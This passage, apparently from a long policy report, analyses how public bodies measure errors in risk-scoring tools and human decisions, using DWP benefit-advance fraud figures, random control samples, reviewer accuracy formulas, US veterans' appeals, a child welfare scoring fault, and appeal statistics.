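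The natural reading is that half the sample came from each group. But in that case, without reweighting, the model could not have scored 2.9. Let *H* be the fraud rate among high-risk requests and *L* the rate among low-risk ones. The rate in a half-and-half sample is the average of the two, which gives:

**ratio = H ÷ ((H + L) / 2) = 2H / (H + L)**

This reaches its maximum, 2, when *L* is zero. Even a perfect model, with no fraud among the requests it passed, would appear only twice as good as the sample, because half of the sample consists of the model's own high-risk cases.

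The department must therefore have done something else. It may have drawn the same fraction of each group, such as 1% of high-risk requests and 1% of low-risk ones, which would be "equal proportions" in another sense. Or it may have drawn equal numbers and then weighted them by the size of each group. Both methods estimate the fraud rate among all requests the model scored, so the ratio would mean a high-risk request is 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one, which would be an improvement on picking requests at random. An arithmetic mistake is also possible, but nothing published points to one.

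On this reading, the figure also has an implication for missed cases:

**share of fraud caught (recall) = share of requests flagged × 2.9**

If the model flags 5% of requests, those requests contain 14.5% of the fraud, and the other 85.5% is in requests it did not flag. The share it actually flags is not public, because the department withholds how widely it uses the model under a legal exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention.

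Other published figures narrow the possibilities. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the UK civil liberties group Big Brother Watch puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year. The department's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, told MPs in a letter that employees rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, or roughly 2,300 a year (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The table combines these figures with the ratio of 2.9 to show what three assumed flagging rates would imply.

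| If the model flags | Requests flagged a year | Hit rate | Share of fraud caught | Fraudulent requests a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of requests | 10,000 | 23% | 3% | 80,000 |
| 5% of requests | 50,000 | 5% | 15% | 16,000 |
| 10% of requests | 100,000 | 2% | 29% | 8,000 |

Either the model is fairly precise but catches very little of the fraud, or it catches more but, for each fraudulent request it stops, sends dozens of honest people for a check. These are rough estimates because the ratio covers one year and the rejections cover three. Other fraud controls may also block payment of some fraudulent requests that the model misses.

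The official estimate of losses is too wide to help choose between the rows. Schofield puts fraud in advances in 2024–25 at between £0 and £60 million. The average advance is about £570, so even 80,000 fraudulent requests would come to around £46 million, within that range.

### Savings, and what the department has not measured

Schofield says that the model has directly saved less than £5 million in three years, and that better controls overall have indirectly prevented a much larger volume of fraud. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, a journalist's investigation, Trendall (2026) puts the direct saving at no more than about £1.6 million a year. The department did not tell him whether this exceeded its spending on the tool. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told him that the small gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

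The argument about indirect prevention has some merit, because fraudsters who expect a check may not apply, and the 7,000 rejections do not include frauds that nobody attempted. Estimated fraud has also fallen a long way since the audit office's report. But the department introduced several controls over the same period, and it is unclear from the fall alone how much each one contributed. Before it used the model and the other data-driven controls, the department required every claimant to attend a meeting in person to get an advance. A fair comparison would also count the journeys that honest claimants no longer have to make, which favours the model.

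Schofield also admits in his letter that the department has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent, and that it infers the level from its wider fraud statistics. This is hard to reconcile with the random control sample, because the department needed a fraud rate for that sample to calculate the 2.9. If the sample represents all the requests the model scored, its fraud rate is an estimate of the proportion that he says the department does not measure exactly.

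One innocent explanation is that the sample may be too small for a useful estimate. Another is that the department may regard an employee's quick refusal as weaker evidence than a full inquiry. Either would also make the 2.9 less certain. Suppose employees found 30 fraudulent requests in a representative sample of 1,000, while 8.7% of high-risk requests were fraudulent. The ratio would be 2.9, but the uncertainty in the sample alone would allow anything from about 2.1 to 4.5. The department published its figure without a sample size or a margin of error.

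DWP reviews its main benefits more thoroughly. *Background information and methodology note unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* describes annual exercises in which independent, specially trained staff review randomly selected cases. In 2025–26 this sampling covered benefits that made up 91% of benefit spending, according to the head of the National Audit Office (Davies (2026), *Report on Accounts*). The samples indicate that overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% of spending on the benefit to 8.5% in a year. A count of detected frauds could not have shown this, because detections can fall either when there is less fraud or when staff get worse at finding it.

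Random samples also reveal errors that a fraud model is not trained to detect, such as underpayments. Davies reports that official mistakes led to underpayments of an estimated £1.2 billion in 2025–26. Claimants missed out on a further £3.7 billion because of their own errors, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their benefit. People who are getting too little money may not know that they have anything to complain about.

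The department decided to retrain the advances model after its fairness assessment found disparities by age and nationality. Trendall reported in April 2026 that an "effectiveness assessment" would follow that year. The permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July 2026, and the committee published the letter on 3 September (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). To interpret the 2.9 properly, an outsider would need to know how many requests were sampled from each group, how many were rejected in each, and the weights used to combine them.

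Trendall explains that the department believes details of the model could help people defraud it. This is a sensible reason to withhold the features the model uses, since a fraudster could alter a claim to avoid them. It is a weaker reason to withhold sample sizes, because they would not help anyone disguise a claim and the department has already disclosed that its staff reject only about 2,300 of the model's referrals a year.

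### Letting a model choose claims for review

The same issue is about to arise on a much larger scale. In 2022 the department set up Targeted Case Review, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims that may be incorrect. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records over 1 million claims reviewed by the end of March 2025 and expected savings of over £1 billion. The department planned to have the equivalent of 5,930 full-time staff on the reviews, including some from a private contractor, and to save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

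In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to pick Universal Credit claims for review. The department said staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

As with air passengers, having a person decide every selected claim does not affect the claims that the model leaves out. If the model chose all the claims to be reviewed, the department would gradually lose its evidence about the types of claim that the model does not select, and later versions would be trained only on claims that earlier versions had chosen. Reserving a fixed share of reviews for randomly chosen claims would prevent this. The programme is large enough that this share could be small. In a million reviews, 5,000 random ones would be 0.5% of the total and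 would measure an error rate of around 10% to within about 0.8 percentage points.

The annual fraud survey already provides a random sample of Universal Credit claims, which could supply part of the evidence needed. The department would have to run the model on these claims and see which of the incorrect ones it would have selected. This would estimate recall directly without putting any more claimants through a review.

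MPs have struggled to get figures about such models. On 9 October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many referrals staff upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it included no referral numbers. The wording may be accurate, since the advances model sends requests to an employee who decides whether to pay, and a case review checks whether a claim is correct. But the department had relevant figures on the advances model, including the 7,000 rejections that Schofield had already disclosed to another group of MPs.

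### Rules that require random checks

In Germany, the law sets requirements for selecting cases, rather than leaving this to the department that runs the software. Section 88(5) of the tax code, in force in this form since 2017, allows tax offices to use automated risk-management systems to decide which cases need further investigation. The system must ensure that officials fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases. Officials must also check the cases the system flags and be able to select others themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the system is meeting its aims.

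The flags direct officials to likely errors, officials can add cases they suspect for reasons that are not in the data, and the random cases can reveal errors that the other two methods miss. The law does not define a "sufficient" number of random cases, and the right number depends on the purpose. About 500 could measure a 2% error rate for the whole country to within 1.2 percentage points. But the federal states administer income tax, and measuring the rate as precisely in each of the sixteen would take about 8,000 in total. The same section forbids publishing details that could endanger equal and lawful taxation, so taxpayers may be unable to find out how many cases their tax office considers sufficient.

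Canadian officials plan spot checks on a model used in employment insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. When staff are short of time, a plan is easier to abandon than a legal duty, and random checks are an obvious thing to cut because most find nothing. The Canadian checks will reveal more if staff choose cases at random and include those the model passes. If staff open only results that look odd to them, they may correct some errors, but they will not learn the error rate.

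### What a random check costs the person checked

Most people in a control sample have done nothing wrong. Of the 500 passed claims drawn at random in the example above, about 490 were correct, so the office examined 49 correct claims for each error it found. The risk-targeted check of borderline claims examined nine correct claims for each error. People may never notice a check done entirely on paper, but the burden can be considerable if they have to find documents, answer questions and wait.

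The UK's case reviews give some idea of how heavy the burden on claimants can be. The reviews are targeted, not random, but a claimant has to do the same work whatever the reason for selection. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a woman whose claim the department reviewed repeatedly although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. One account cannot show how common such harm is. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the scheme and is based on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review. Twenty-two interviews are enough to identify kinds of difficulty, but not to estimate how common they are among more than a million claims. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* presents a further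 report from the same research programme, published in September 2026, on how to make the process fairer.

Random selection spreads the burden of checks evenly across the people it affects. In the example, each person with a passed claim has a 1 in 180 chance of a check each year, and about 1 in 32,000 would be checked two years in a row. Risk-targeted selection tends to pick the same people repeatedly, because whatever made their claims look risky last year is often still true. With random selection, an authority can also truthfully tell people that it chose them by chance and does not suspect them of anything.

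An authority can reduce the burden further by checking the existing file first and contacting the person only if something in it seems inconsistent. It can also continue payments during the check. Excluding people whom a check might seriously harm may be humane, but the sample then provides no information about them, and the software may make mistakes specific to people who are ill or in crisis. Checking only their files would be a reasonable compromise, although it would miss errors that only the claimant could point out.

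For benefit advances, the department could also spare honest people the wait by paying the sampled low-risk requests at once and checking them afterwards. This would not cost much. If 3% of 500 such requests were fraudulent, the department would pay out about £8,600 that an earlier check might have stopped, and it could try to recover the money. But the test would no longer be blind, because employees could tell from the early payment which requests the model had rated as low risk.

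## How well reviewers recognise a wrong outcome

A random sample measures only the errors that reviewers notice. In the sampling examples above, staff at the benefits office always reached the right answer once they had examined a claim in full. Real reviewers approve some wrong outcomes and object to some correct ones. How often they do this depends on what the file contains, what they count as an error, and whether they can see the earlier result.

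### What the reviewer reads, and what counts as an error

A reviewer usually has the application form, the supporting documents, the officer's notes and the decision letter. These are enough to check whether the letter matches the notes and the notes match the documents, but they will not reveal a good forgery.

Even a check on paper can go wrong. In *An inspection of visit visa operations*, Neal (2023), who later held Bolt's post as chief inspector, describes an applicant who wanted to spend two months with a friend in the UK. The officer refused the visa because he or she doubted the friendship, the accommodation and the applicant's funds. A manager reviewed the whole case and raised no problem. Neal's inspectors then found that the refusal cited a rule about sponsors, although its reasons concerned whether the visit was genuine. They also found two factual mistakes in the manager's review,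 including a statement that staff had carried out the extra checks required. The Home Office replied that the officer had cited the rule on genuine visits, that the case needed no extra checks, and that the manager had made neither mistake. It accepted that the letter contained some bad grammar and should have cited one more rule. The manager, the inspectors and the department each took a different view of what was wrong with the same short file.

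Reviewers also need a standard of error, meaning a rule for how bad a decision must be before they object. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, sets out the options. A deferential reviewer objects only to clear mistakes, while a strict one may replace the official's judgement with their own. Some agencies ask reviewers to predict whether a court would overturn the decision. That gives the standard some outside authority, but it can distract reviewers from the official's reasoning, which matters because an official who reaches the right result for the wrong reasons may get the next case wrong.

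An accuracy rate means little unless the authority publishes the standard used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues also warn that reviewers can come to apply the same written standard less strictly because managers want better figures.

### Automation bias and deference to colleagues

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. Researchers first described it in aircraft crews. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) apply the idea to public administration and distinguish two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* occurs when someone overlooks a problem because the software raised no alarm. For example, an officer might miss a forged letter in a case the software passed. A *commission error* occurs when someone follows a wrong prompt, for example by treating an ordinary bank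 statement as suspicious because the software flagged the application.

Studies in other fields suggest that the bias worsens when people do several tasks at once or cannot easily check the output. It can also worsen when the work is so undemanding that people stop concentrating. The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even when it is right.

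There is less evidence from public administration, and it is more mixed. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in all. Participants acted as school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They read a written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of future performance, which some believed came from an algorithm and others from a person. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a person's in any of the experiments. Civil servants, who took part in the third, were less likely to follow the algorithm's, perhaps because a scandal over an algorithm used by the Dutch tax authorities had just been in the news. In one experiment, participants relied on a low score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan name.

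The experiments compared advice from a machine with advice from a human. Equal results are weak reassurance about review, because people may have relied heavily on both. A reviewer who reads a colleague's decision is in much the same position as one who reads a risk score.

Loyalty and rank can add to the effect. Ho and colleagues note that reviewers who are junior to the people they review may fear for their careers, and that friends may go easy on each other. Outsiders are more independent, but they tend to know less about the work, so officials may dismiss their findings.

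It is also hard to prove that bias affected a particular decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's rules on human oversight, points out that calling a decision biased requires knowing what the correct decision was. A software developer's statistical measure of fairness may give a different answer from a court's reading of discrimination law.

### Deciding again without seeing the first result

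One remedy is a *blind second decision*, in which another officer decides the case from the beginning without seeing the earlier result. Someone checking a decision looks for a reason to object and can stop if the decision seems defensible, whereas a blind officer has no decision to defer to and has to work through the evidence to reach one. The UK uses this method for risk ratings in its control sample for benefit advances.

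The method takes about as much work as deciding the case the first time, and some of the disagreements it produces are not errors. Ho and colleagues cite two judges in one US hearing office who dealt with the same population of disability claimants, where one granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. If both had decided the same claims at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 70% of them. Differences that large may well come from a misunderstanding of the rules, but smaller ones are normal where the law leaves room for judgement. Someone therefore has to read both sets of reasons and decide which decision, if either, was wrong. Hiding the original result from the reviewer also doesn't help when the file is incomplete.

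### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

An authority that knows how often its reviewers are wrong can correct its error rate accordingly. The calculation needs two properties of the reviewers:

- **Sensitivity (Se)** is the share of wrong outcomes that they recognise as wrong. It is the same as recall, applied to people instead of software.
- **Specificity (Sp)** is the share of sound outcomes that they accept as sound.

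If *p* is the true error rate, the rate that reviewers report, *q*, combines the real errors they catch with the sound cases they wrongly fault:

**q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)**

Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate:

**p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions but also fault 2% of sound ones (the numbers are invented). The review would produce these results:

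| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong decision** | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| **Sound decision** | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 316 | 9,684 | 10,000 |

The reported error rate is 3.16%, more than one and a half times the true rate. These reviewers judge 98 of every 100 sound cases correctly, but sound cases are so much more common than wrong ones that about 62% of the reported errors are false. The reviewers also approve 80 wrong decisions.

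Putting 3.16% into the second formula returns the true 2%, but only with the right values for the reviewers. The estimate is very sensitive to specificity when errors are rare:

| Assumed specificity, with sensitivity at 60% | Estimated true error rate |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0.3% |
| 98% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 3.7% |

An error in the assumed sensitivity matters less. If the office assumed 50% or 70% instead of 60%, it would estimate 2.4% or 1.7%. The correction also makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide, because it divides the margin by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.58 here.

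An authority can measure these properties by having a panel settle the right answer for a set of files, then slipping those files into reviewers' ordinary work. Estimating a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 files known to have been decided correctly. Few public bodies are likely to run a test that large, but a smaller one would at least show whether reviewers catch most errors or hardly any.

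If two reviewers must agree before recording an error, they fault fewer sound decisions than a single reviewer would, but they also miss more wrong ones. If they judge independently, they catch 36% of wrong decisions and fault only 0.04% of sound ones. In the example they would report 76 errors, of which 72 are real. They would miss the other 128 of the 200 wrong decisions, and a manager who sees only the reported error rate of 0.76% would think the office much better than it is.

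### Quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, hears appeals from veterans refused disability compensation and other benefits. Human judges decided the cases studied here and no software sorted them, but the Board ran a review programme that allows an unusually clean test of whether reviewers improve decisions.

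*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals from 2003 to 2016. The Board picked 5–10% of draft decisions at random for review by a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they suggested a correction to the judge in a memorandum. Because the selection was random, the review should have been the only difference between the reviewed and unreviewed decisions. If the attorneys had removed many errors, fewer veterans should have appealed against the reviewed decisions, and the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims should have sent fewer of them back. The review had no appreciable effect on either outcome.

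The Board nevertheless told Congress that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020), in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, conclude that the Board used the programme to placate its overseers with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames had run the review office. Internal records suggested that the programme's two aims conflicted, since every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate.

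The reviewers applied a very lenient standard. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the attorneys found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. If the court's findings are taken as correct, the attorneys caught at most about 17% of these errors. An accuracy rate of 91–95% also means that they objected to only 5–9% of drafts. Even if judges had corrected all of those drafts, the court would not have returned many fewer cases.

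*Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that when veterans appealed against decisions the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. This figure doesn't show how common errors were across all decisions, because veterans and their lawyers choose which ones to appeal. If they appealed against one decision in twenty and the court returned 75% of those, this would establish errors in fewer than 4% of all decisions, which is compatible with 95% accuracy. The random comparison and the one-sixth figure are stronger evidence, because the first compares groups formed by chance and the second compares two verdicts on the same decisions.

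The Board still used a lenient standard when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) testified that attorneys looked only for errors the Board called "undebatable". A majority of the attorneys and their chief had to agree before they could send feedback to a judge. As in the example with two reviewers, such a rule protects judges from unfounded criticism but leaves more errors unreported.

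In fiscal year 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts decided under the Board's newer appeals procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The court was returning about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. Board officials replied that the court rarely reverses the result and mostly returns cases because the Board has not explained its decision well enough, a requirement that the law leaves vague. In many of these cases, the two sides agree to the return in mediation, without a judge examining the case. These are fair reasons not to count every returned case as a wrong denial. But a veteran whose case is returned has to wait for another decision, and court officials told the auditors that such agreements generally involve an admission of a factual or legal error or a need for more information.

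The Board also could not say whether a recorded error led to a better decision. Judges could ignore the memoranda, and according to Curda, nobody monitored whether they corrected the errors before the decisions went out. The earlier study may therefore have found no effect both because reviewers recognised too few errors and because judges did not act on the ones reviewers did recognise.

### Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

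A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test that would have been unethical to run deliberately. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to *screen in*, meaning send for investigation. In August 2016 the hotline introduced a tool that gives each call a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child in the case will later enter care or be the subject of another call. If the estimated risk of entering care reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

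For some time the tool miscalculated some scores because its live database queries wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared staff's decisions with both the score they saw and the score they should have seen. Most of the scoring errors were small.

Staff relied on more than the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only around 30% of the rest. They appear to have had good reason, because after visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and 15% of the others.

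Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They chose to investigate 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. The difference suggests they had some ability to recognise a false alarm. The researchers found no such clear pattern for overestimated cases below the highest scores.

The workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that people trained after its introduction might do worse. The recalculated score is only a better estimate of risk, so a decision that departs from it is not necessarily a mistake.

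The fault was discovered only some time after the tool was introduced. The researchers suggest that workers might have noticed it if the screen had shown the data behind each score, which implies that they had not. Workers could make a sensible decision about one child without realising that the software was faulty, because a surprising score in a single case has many other possible explanations. Only a comparison of the live inputs with recalculated ones established which data were wrong and in how many cases. An authority could run this comparison routinely and also look for clusters of decisions in which staff had departed from the score.

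### Catching bias as opposed to miscalculation

More recent experiments on whether people can correct unfairness in an algorithm's advice have produced conflicting results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. For some, the system was designed to be fair, and for others it discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased.

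The reviewers often rejected the advice, but not selectively. Frequent overruling is poor evidence of good oversight if reviewers are as likely to overrule good advice as bad. The Commission's summary of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination. This fits the scholar Ben Green's argument against relying on human oversight. The fair system reduced but did not eliminate gender bias in the decisions.

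One explanation is that reviewers can seldom detect discrimination, like the unequal burdens in visa sorting, from a single file. The Allegheny workers had an easier task because a family's records could directly contradict the score.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a field experiment in child protection. Staff without an algorithm screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children, while staff who had the algorithm's help produced smaller disparities. The researchers also estimated that staff and algorithm together produced smaller disparities in investigations by race, gender and income than the algorithm would have produced alone. Their advantage over the algorithm alone on disparities in children's health was not statistically significant. These comparisons with the algorithm alone are less secure than the comparison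 between the two groups of staff, because the algorithm never decided real cases by itself.

The two experiments differ in task, setting and outcome, so they don't show that one group of professionals is better at oversight than another. The child protection study has the advantage of using real decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, criticises most empirical work on oversight for using artificial checking tasks and substitute measures of success. Such experiments can show that people miss errors, but the rate may be quite different in an office where mistakes have consequences and reviewers have more files waiting.

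### Weak checks on visa routing in the UK

Workload was part of the problem when Neal's inspectors visited the Croydon and Liverpool visa offices in the winter of 2022–23. The complexity routing that replaced the streaming tool sends "non-complex" applications to junior officers and "complex" ones to more senior officers. Under Home Office guidance, managers were supposed to review 10% of decisions of both types every day. The design is sound because it covers passed cases as well as flagged ones, but Neal was concerned that managers were not fully following the guidance. They did fewer reviews when many new staff arrived, which is when mistakes are most likely.

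The inspectors examined 100 applications, 16 of which a manager or colleague had reviewed. They had concerns about the quality of two of those reviews, including the one of the disputed refusal. That is 13%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. Neal saw no clear sign that anyone checked the reviewers.

Junior officers could also correct the sorting by sending an application on to a senior officer as complex. In Liverpool, they did not learn whether the senior officer agreed, so they could not tell whether their judgement was right. They had a target of 40 to 50 applications a day, and those they sent on did not count towards it, so they lost time if they acted on a suspicion that the software was wrong.

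Other errors went unrecorded because staff who found mistakes in the data entered at the start of the process often fixed them on the spot, which was quicker than reporting them. This helped that applicant, but the people entering the data did not learn from the mistakes.

Neal nevertheless judged the routing tool generally accurate and found that officers mostly weighed the evidence soundly. He criticised the Home Office for lacking the routine checks needed to monitor whether the routing worked. Managers had begun to revise its existing checks at a workshop in December 2022.

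### When officers and software share an error

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) checks some of its tools more systematically, but the check measures agreement between officers and the tools. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers two tools, similar to the visitor visa tool, that sort work permit applications from people already in the country. Staff monitor whether officers would make the same positive findings as the tools. The department says this process "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools".

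If officers and tools reach the same results, the tools have probably not added a new bias to those approvals. But as with the visitor visa tool, agreement does not rule out a mistake that officers habitually make. Here the department's staff also wrote all the rules, and experienced officers help to review them.

Suppose software approves 1,000 applications and officers agree with 990 of the approvals. Thirty of those 990 applications include a forged employer's letter of a type that neither the software nor the officers recognise. Agreement is 99%, the rate the department reported for its visitor visa tool, but at least 3% of the approvals are wrong. The ten disagreements do not necessarily show software errors, because the officer may be mistaken.

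A sample made up entirely of approvals also cannot expose an officer who approves every file without reading it, because that officer would agree with the software 100% of the time. Mixing in files that deserve refusal would solve this, provided officers cannot tell which files were added. Hiding the tool's result, as the visitor visa test did, would also help. In ordinary work permit processing, officers receive a spreadsheet that shows how the tool sorted each application. IRCC says it presents the result neutrally and trains officers not to let it influence them. If officers doing the agreement check saw the same spreadsheet, a high rate of agreement would be even weaker evidence.

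Low agreement is more informative, since it shows that something needs investigating. High agreement mainly shows that the software does what officers would have done, which is useful to know when the purpose is to save officers' time. But finding an error that both made takes evidence that neither used. Neal describes UK teams that check whether the original decision was correct for visitors who later claimed asylum, applied to stay or broke their visa conditions. Some of these decisions will have been right at the time, because a visitor's plans or the situation at home can change. Refused applicants have no such later record, so to test its refusals an authority has to ask them for evidence that the first officer did not have.

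## What appeals and complaints reveal

People who appeal a refusal often bring new evidence, which can expose mistakes that officers and software share. But automated triage leaves many people unaware that there is anything to appeal.

### From a wrong outcome to a corrected one

An appeal corrects a wrong outcome only if the person affected learns of the outcome, suspects an error, has the means to challenge it, reaches a reviewer with the power to reverse it, and wins. Some people drop out at each step, and the losses compound. In an invented example, an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 95% read and understand the refusal letter, half of those suspect a mistake, and 30% of those have the time, money and help to challenge it. If 90% of the challengers reach a reviewer who can change the result and 70% of those win, the office corrects about 90 of the 1,000 refusals.

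Even a modest fee can stop a challenge. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the immigration and asylum tribunal closed 17,000 appeals between April and June 2026 and struck out 17% of them because nobody had paid the fee. Some of those appellants may have decided their case was weak, but the tribunal never examined the merits.

The table shows where the process breaks down for three kinds of wrong outcome.

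| Step | Wrongly refused | Wrongly flagged, then delayed or investigated | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the outcome | Yes, from a letter | Notices the wait or the questions, but not the flag | Yes |
| Suspects an error | Often | Seldom, because waits and checks look routine | Perhaps, but has no reason to report it |
| Can afford a challenge | Depends on money, health and help | The same, and the wait may end before the complaint does | Does not arise |
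| Reaches a reviewer who can reverse it | Usually | Rarely, because most appeal rights apply only to decisions | Does not arise |
| Wins | If the evidence is good enough | Hard to prove from a single file | Does not arise |

Complaints reveal some problems that appeals do not, because a person can complain about delay or rudeness without having been refused. An ombudsman may then find that an application took too long. But the correspondence does not mention that the software flagged the application, so the applicant will complain about a slow office, and the ombudsman may never ask how the software sorted the case. Similarly, if the software fails to flag a message to a benefits office from someone in danger, that person will notice only that the reply was slow.

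Allowing tribunal appeals only against refusals may also distort officials' decisions, because it gives officials a reason to approve doubtful cases. The number of successful appeals would then fall while decisions got worse.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Suppose a benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of the claimants appeal, and 300 of them win. If the tribunal is always right, 300 of the refusals were wrong and 200 were right, but nobody has tested the other 9,500. The error rate for all refusals could be anywhere from 3%, if the untested ones were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

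With *N* refusals, *A* appeals and *W* wins, the limits are:

**lowest possible error rate = W / N**

**highest possible error rate = (W + N − A) / N**

The width of the range is (*N* − *A*) / *N*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed, which is 95% here. If more or fewer appeals succeed, the range moves up or down but does not narrow.

It is tempting to use the success rate of 60% as an estimate of the error rate. This would be correct only if people with a wrong refusal and people with a right one were equally likely to appeal. Those with a wrong refusal may appeal more often because they have better cases and advisers take them on. They may also appeal less often, if the office makes most of its mistakes with people who are very ill or who struggle with forms. If people with a wrong refusal are *k* times as likely to appeal as the others, then:

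**odds that a refusal was wrong = odds that an appeal succeeds / k**

The odds of success here are 300 to 200, or 1.5. The table gives the error rate for four values of *k*.

| *k* | Refusals that were wrong | Share of wrong refusals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 4% |
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 10 | 13% | 23% |
| 30 | 5% | 63% |

Every row produces 500 appeals and 300 wins, so an office cannot tell from its appeal figures which row describes it. A change in the success rate is also hard to interpret, because the rate would rise if a charity began helping the people with the strongest cases, even if the office decided claims just as before.

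### Internal and independent review of UK disability benefit

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must ask the Department for Work and Pensions to look at it again (a "mandatory reconsideration") before appealing to an independent tribunal.

DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions, made after a health assessment between 2021 and 2025, through reconsideration and appeal. Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20% of them. Of the reconsiderations the department completed, 16% changed the award and 34% led to an appeal. The department conceded 19% of the appeals before a hearing, and the tribunal overturned the department's decision in 65% of the cases it heard. Of all the initial decisions, claimants appealed against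 7% and the tribunal overturned 3%.

The gap between 16% and 65% is not enough to show that an independent reviewer is four times better at finding errors. The two reviewers see different cases, since people who persist after losing once may have stronger claims or more help. The tribunal can also question the claimant in person. Even so, the department had already examined each of these cases at least twice and could have conceded before the hearing.

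The numbers of changed decisions are more informative than the percentages. Reconsideration changed roughly 110,000 decisions. After claimants appealed, the department or the tribunal changed roughly 150,000 that reconsideration had upheld or only partly changed. So more than half of the changes came after reconsideration, and only a third of the people who completed it went on to appeal. Some of those who didn't appeal probably had good cases too, though nobody knows how many.

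Taxpayers in France, Germany and the Netherlands must also object to the tax authority before they can go to court, according to De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (2026), which compares how eleven legal systems would treat the same hypothetical cases. Some Dutch scholars regard this stage as a key way to find errors in automated decisions early. It can be, but the British figures suggest that a claimant who stops there may lose a case that a tribunal would have allowed.

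An independent hearing also takes much longer. The median reconsideration of a new PIP claim took 43 days in April 2026. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* reports that between April and June 2026 the average benefit case was 37 weeks old when the tribunal closed it. The tribunal had 129,000 open benefit cases at the end of June, 63% more than a year earlier, although a fault in the data may have inflated this total by about 5,000. It overturned 60% of the decisions it heard that quarter, with rates of 67% for PIP and 45% for Universal Credit.

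These figures show how much an internal review can leave uncorrected in a system where claimants get a written decision and a clear right of appeal, which people sorted by software usually lack. They do not measure the accuracy of automated triage, because an official decides a PIP claim after an assessment by a health professional, and the tribunal's statistics do not record whether software had flagged a case.

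### Refusals by US Medicare Advantage insurers

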